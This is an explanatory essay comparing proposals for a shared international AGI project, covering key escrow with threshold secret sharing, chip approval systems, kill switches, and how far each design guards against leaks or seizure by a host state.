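Once the project had trained a model, it might send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in allied countries. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. The comparison has a serious weakness. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but a licensee that copied the weights would still have the original file. Every licensee's government would also be in a position to obtain a usable model.

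*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests ways to make a US government-run AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to block new training runs and some uses of finished models. Any member of the technical staff could order a short emergency halt, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could also dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. Foreign governments would have no control over the project, though a separate team would develop ways to verify future treaties.

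None of these proposals is for one company with walled-off national units, such as one in the United States and another in China. Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of spying and theft. Forethought would invite China to join its project, but not as a founder, so China would have no part of the encrypted weights. Both plans mostly avoid the hardest problem for segregated development, which is satisfying two rival governments at once.

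### How a threshold scheme works

Forethought suggests dividing control of the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, the standard threshold scheme. The scheme works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line

7 + 3*x*.

All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three people receive the values of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3.

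| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13, remainder 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16, remainder 5 | 5 |

If holders 1 and 2 combine their shares, they find that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first share gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. With shares 1 and 3, the line goes from 10 to 5 in two steps. The change is −5, or 6 modulo 11, so each step is again 3 and the secret is again 7. Holders 2 and 3 can subtract 3 twice from 2, which gives −4, or 7 modulo 11.

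A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the secret and the random number add up to 10, but each possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one random number that fits. Holder 1 can only guess, however powerful their computer is.

For six of nine founders, the line becomes a curve with five random numbers:

*s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

Here *s* is the secret, and each founder receives one point on the curve as a share. Any six points determine the curve and therefore *s*, while five are consistent with every possible value of *s*. If three founders lost their shares or refused to cooperate, the others could still recover the secret, but any four could block a release.

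In practice the founders would split an encryption key, not the weights. The project would encrypt the two terabytes of weights with the key and could then store copies anywhere, because the encrypted file is useless without the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and so is each share of it. Splitting the weights directly would produce nine shares of two terabytes each and offer no more practical protection.

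Whoever creates the key needs to be trustworthy, since they could keep a copy. The founders can avoid having to trust a single creator by generating the key together. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a method in which three sites each keep a secret share and contribute to a joint public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. Decrypting a result takes a contribution from every site, so no computer ever has to hold the whole secret key.

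The encryption scheme gives every founder an equal share of the key, regardless of its voting power. Any six of the eight other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, so it might have good reason to object. The project could encrypt the weights a second time with a key that only the United States held. This would protect the United States from its allies, but would also let it deny them the model.

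### What escrow leaves exposed

A model can't answer questions or be trained while its weights are encrypted in the ordinary way, because the chips have to read the weights to compute with them and, during training, to update them. If six founders approved a 90-day training run, the data centre would hold readable weights for all 90 days. Escrow protects stored copies, but not the running system or any copies made earlier.

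This weakens the protection against American defection. The United States would be most tempted to take over just after the project had built AGI, when the model would probably be running in American data centres. It would not need the other founders' shares of the key, because the model would already be unlocked. It could also keep a secret copy from a previous run, and changing the key later would not affect that copy.

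During a long training run, a project might save its model 1,000 times. The computers could encrypt each saved version with the founders' public key, so the six governments wouldn't have to meet every time. However, the company running the computers would have to do this honestly and delete its own readable copies, and nobody can prove that all copies of a file are gone. If the company stopped depositing new versions, the founders would control only an increasingly outdated model.

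Cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it, which would solve much of this problem if it were efficient enough. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, three sites fitted a model of lymphoma patients' survival, and the results differed from those of an ordinary calculation by less than two parts in a trillion. But such a model has only a handful of parameters, while a frontier model may have a trillion. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) consider cryptographic methods too computationally demanding for training large models.

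Under one proposal, each participant holds only part of the model, and the parts change regularly. Suppose the first participant's part multiplies a number by 6 and the second's multiplies it by 2, so together they turn 5 into 60. The first participant then multiplies its part by 3 and the second divides its part by 3, making the parts 18 and ⅔. Together they still turn 5 into 60. A thief who stole the first part before the change and the second part after it would get 5 × 6 × ⅔ = 20 instead of 60. The real system uses random matrices instead of single numbers.

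In tests on models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the models' performance, and changing the parts every 30 seconds made answers 3 percent slower. Repairing a mismatched set of stolen parts by further training took at least 60 percent as much text as training a model from scratch. The results are encouraging, but Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small fraction of the computing power.

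The United States would have half of the computing power in Forethought's project. Suppose a model has 20 parts, and the project keeps four copies of each and randomly assigns each copy to the American half or the other half. The chance that the American half holds at least one copy of a given part is 15 in 16. The chance that it holds at least one copy of every part is about 27 percent, and the same chance arises again each time the project reassigns the parts. The treaty could instead permanently assign half of the parts to other countries. Training would then require constantly exchanging data across oceans, which would probably make it much slower.

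Common forms of distributed training are worse for this purpose. Each data centre trains its own complete copy of the weights for a while, then combines its changes with those of the others. This reduces how much data has to travel, but every country with a data centre gets the whole model. Federated learning, which Abecassis and colleagues mention as a way for countries to keep control of their own data, can have the same effect because it shares the model while keeping the training data at home.

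Measures against theft can also conflict with sharing control. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out protections for models that the most capable states might try to steal. It requires each secure enclave holding weights to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Large transfers must travel on encrypted disks. The standard leaves open how distributed training could work under these rules. Belfield's single cluster would meet them more easily than data centres in several countries, but it would also put every readable copy of the weights within reach of one government.

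Special hardware might reduce the conflict. Gekker and colleagues suggest a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would protect the weights and could support international agreements about who may use them. OpenMined has already tested a simpler arrangement with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), they put a model and a private set of biology questions in the same secure enclave, where each side could approve or refuse any computation the test needed. The test took less than two hours and shows that two organizations can jointly control a running model for a narrow purpose. Keeping that control for months against a government that owns the building where the model runs would be much harder, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns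 that developing weight security against the strongest states could take many years.

### Who can stop the computers

A kill switch is meant to protect the running system, which escrow can't do. Forethought doesn't specify how the switch would work or whether one founder could use it alone. If the switch sent a stop signal over the internet, the United States could disable it by cutting the cable.

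A safer design would make the chips stop unless they kept receiving permission to run. Belfield describes chips with a small additional processor that needs regularly renewed, cryptographically signed approval. He also describes chips that start a training run only after several parties have signed a description of the work. The host could seize such chips but could not forge the other countries' signatures. It might still bypass the extra processor, especially with the chipmaker's help, and the leading chip designers are American.

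Hastings-Woodhouse recommends keeping the data centres disconnected from outside networks for security, and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Even the US president would have to order a halt through a designated person on site. The permission system could probably work in disconnected data centres, because couriers could carry in the signed approvals. A stop order sent from abroad would not get through, but a founder could still stop the chips by withholding its next approval.

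The founders would also have to decide how many approvals the chips need. Suppose that on a given day each founder has an independent 1 percent chance of failing to send one, perhaps because of a technical fault. If the chips need all nine approvals, training has about a 9 percent chance of stopping that day. If they need any six, the chance is about one in a million. But under the six-founder rule, the United States and five allies could continue over the objections of the other three. Requiring all nine approvals would let any one founder threaten to stop the project to win an unrelated dispute.

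Destroying chips would be more drastic. In Forethought's milder version, each founder could destroy only its own chips, so the United States would keep the rest. None of these switches can delete weights that someone has already copied to another computer.

### The designs against the three threats

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Design | Careless employees | Company that gains from leaking | State that seizes or compels |
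|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's nine founders | Weak; many countries share methods | Weak; the contractor may have its own business | Fair for stored weights, weak for running models |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Weak; members share methods widely | Weak; members have national companies to help | Weak; each host controls its site |
| Belfield's allied project | Fair; one country and strict vetting | Fair until licensees receive weights | None against the United States |
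| Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features | Fair; good reporting channels | Fair; the board can block work | None against the United States |
| One company, two walled units (comparison case) | Weak for methods, fair for weights | Weak; both units have the same owner | Weak; each state can compel its own unit |

Careless leaks would become more likely as more people learned the methods. If 3,000 people each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of giving away something important, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one leak each year. Forethought acknowledges that involving more countries could make information harder to protect. Belfield's security rules would help but would also make hiring harder and research slower. He describes government facilities where staff work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones or ordinary office software.

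Vetting also sometimes fails. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on the American atomic bomb and gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Escrow would not have stopped Fuchs, because he could pass on secrets from memory.

Contractors are a weakness in the joint projects. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. The project would own the intellectual property, but a company that also sold smaller models would profit from using the project's methods in them. It would therefore need an organizational firewall between its project staff and its own business, with the same problems as the barriers in banks. The government would at least have a reason to sue over misuse, and one government could inspect both sides of the firewall if they were in the same country. In the partnership of mid-sized powers, a government might welcome the benefit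 to its own companies.

The comparison case gives even less protection against a company that wants to leak, because each government could inspect only one of the two units. A proxy agreement would remove most of the company's reason to own the second unit. Subliminal learning could also pass traits between the two units' models.

In the comparison case, the company could add escrow by splitting the key to each unit's stored weights among the two governments and a neutral country, so that any two could open the file. Neither government could then open the other's stored weights alone or lock the file forever by refusing to cooperate. Each government could still seize the readable copy that its own unit was using.

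A host state can exclude its partners without breaking encryption. In the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada handed over research and sent scientists to the United States. They had no part in the decisions and, as Belfield recounts, the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Allies in the AI project he describes could end up in a similar position. Founding states that held shares of a key and an encrypted copy of the model on their own soil would be better off, provided the copy was recent and they had enough chips to run it.

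### Whether imperfect control is worth having

The proponents don't claim that their plans would keep every secret. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Leaked training methods would threaten the monopoly if non-members had enough chips to use them. Leaks would do much less to weaken the other founders' votes or their control over the chips, so it is reasonable to judge shared control separately from secrecy.

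Shared control could also slow a country that decided to defect. Suppose the United States took over the American data centres when a training run had three months left. With half of the project's chips, it would need about six months to finish. If the other founders owned some of the chips in those data centres and could destroy them, leaving the United States with 30 percent of the total, it would need about ten. The delay would be much shorter if the model were already finished, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

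Early warning is probably the strongest argument for these plans. A government that wanted to take over a joint project would have to expel foreign staff, stop depositing new versions or bypass the approval system, and its partners would notice. Resident monitors can't stop a state from seizing a data centre, but expelling them would be a clear warning. Belfield argues that the start of a large training run would also be harder to hide in a joint project, since the partners would need to know when it would begin and how much computing power it would use.

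Belfield thinks his plan could reassure rivals such as China. They would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the US government would have to persuade several allies to go along with it secretly. The project could also show rivals edited safety assessments without revealing its methods. But the allies would have no votes, and a rival might doubt that the United States would wait for their approval. The founding members in Forethought's proposal would be a more convincing check, if the switches and approvals worked.

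A warning is useful only if the partners can respond in time. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could stop supplying equipment or chips, which would hurt any country trying to keep expanding its data centres, but the chips already installed would keep working for years. An embargo could be a strong deterrent if AI progress took years to turn into a decisive advantage, but if it took weeks, the partners might see the takeover begin and still be unable to do much about it.
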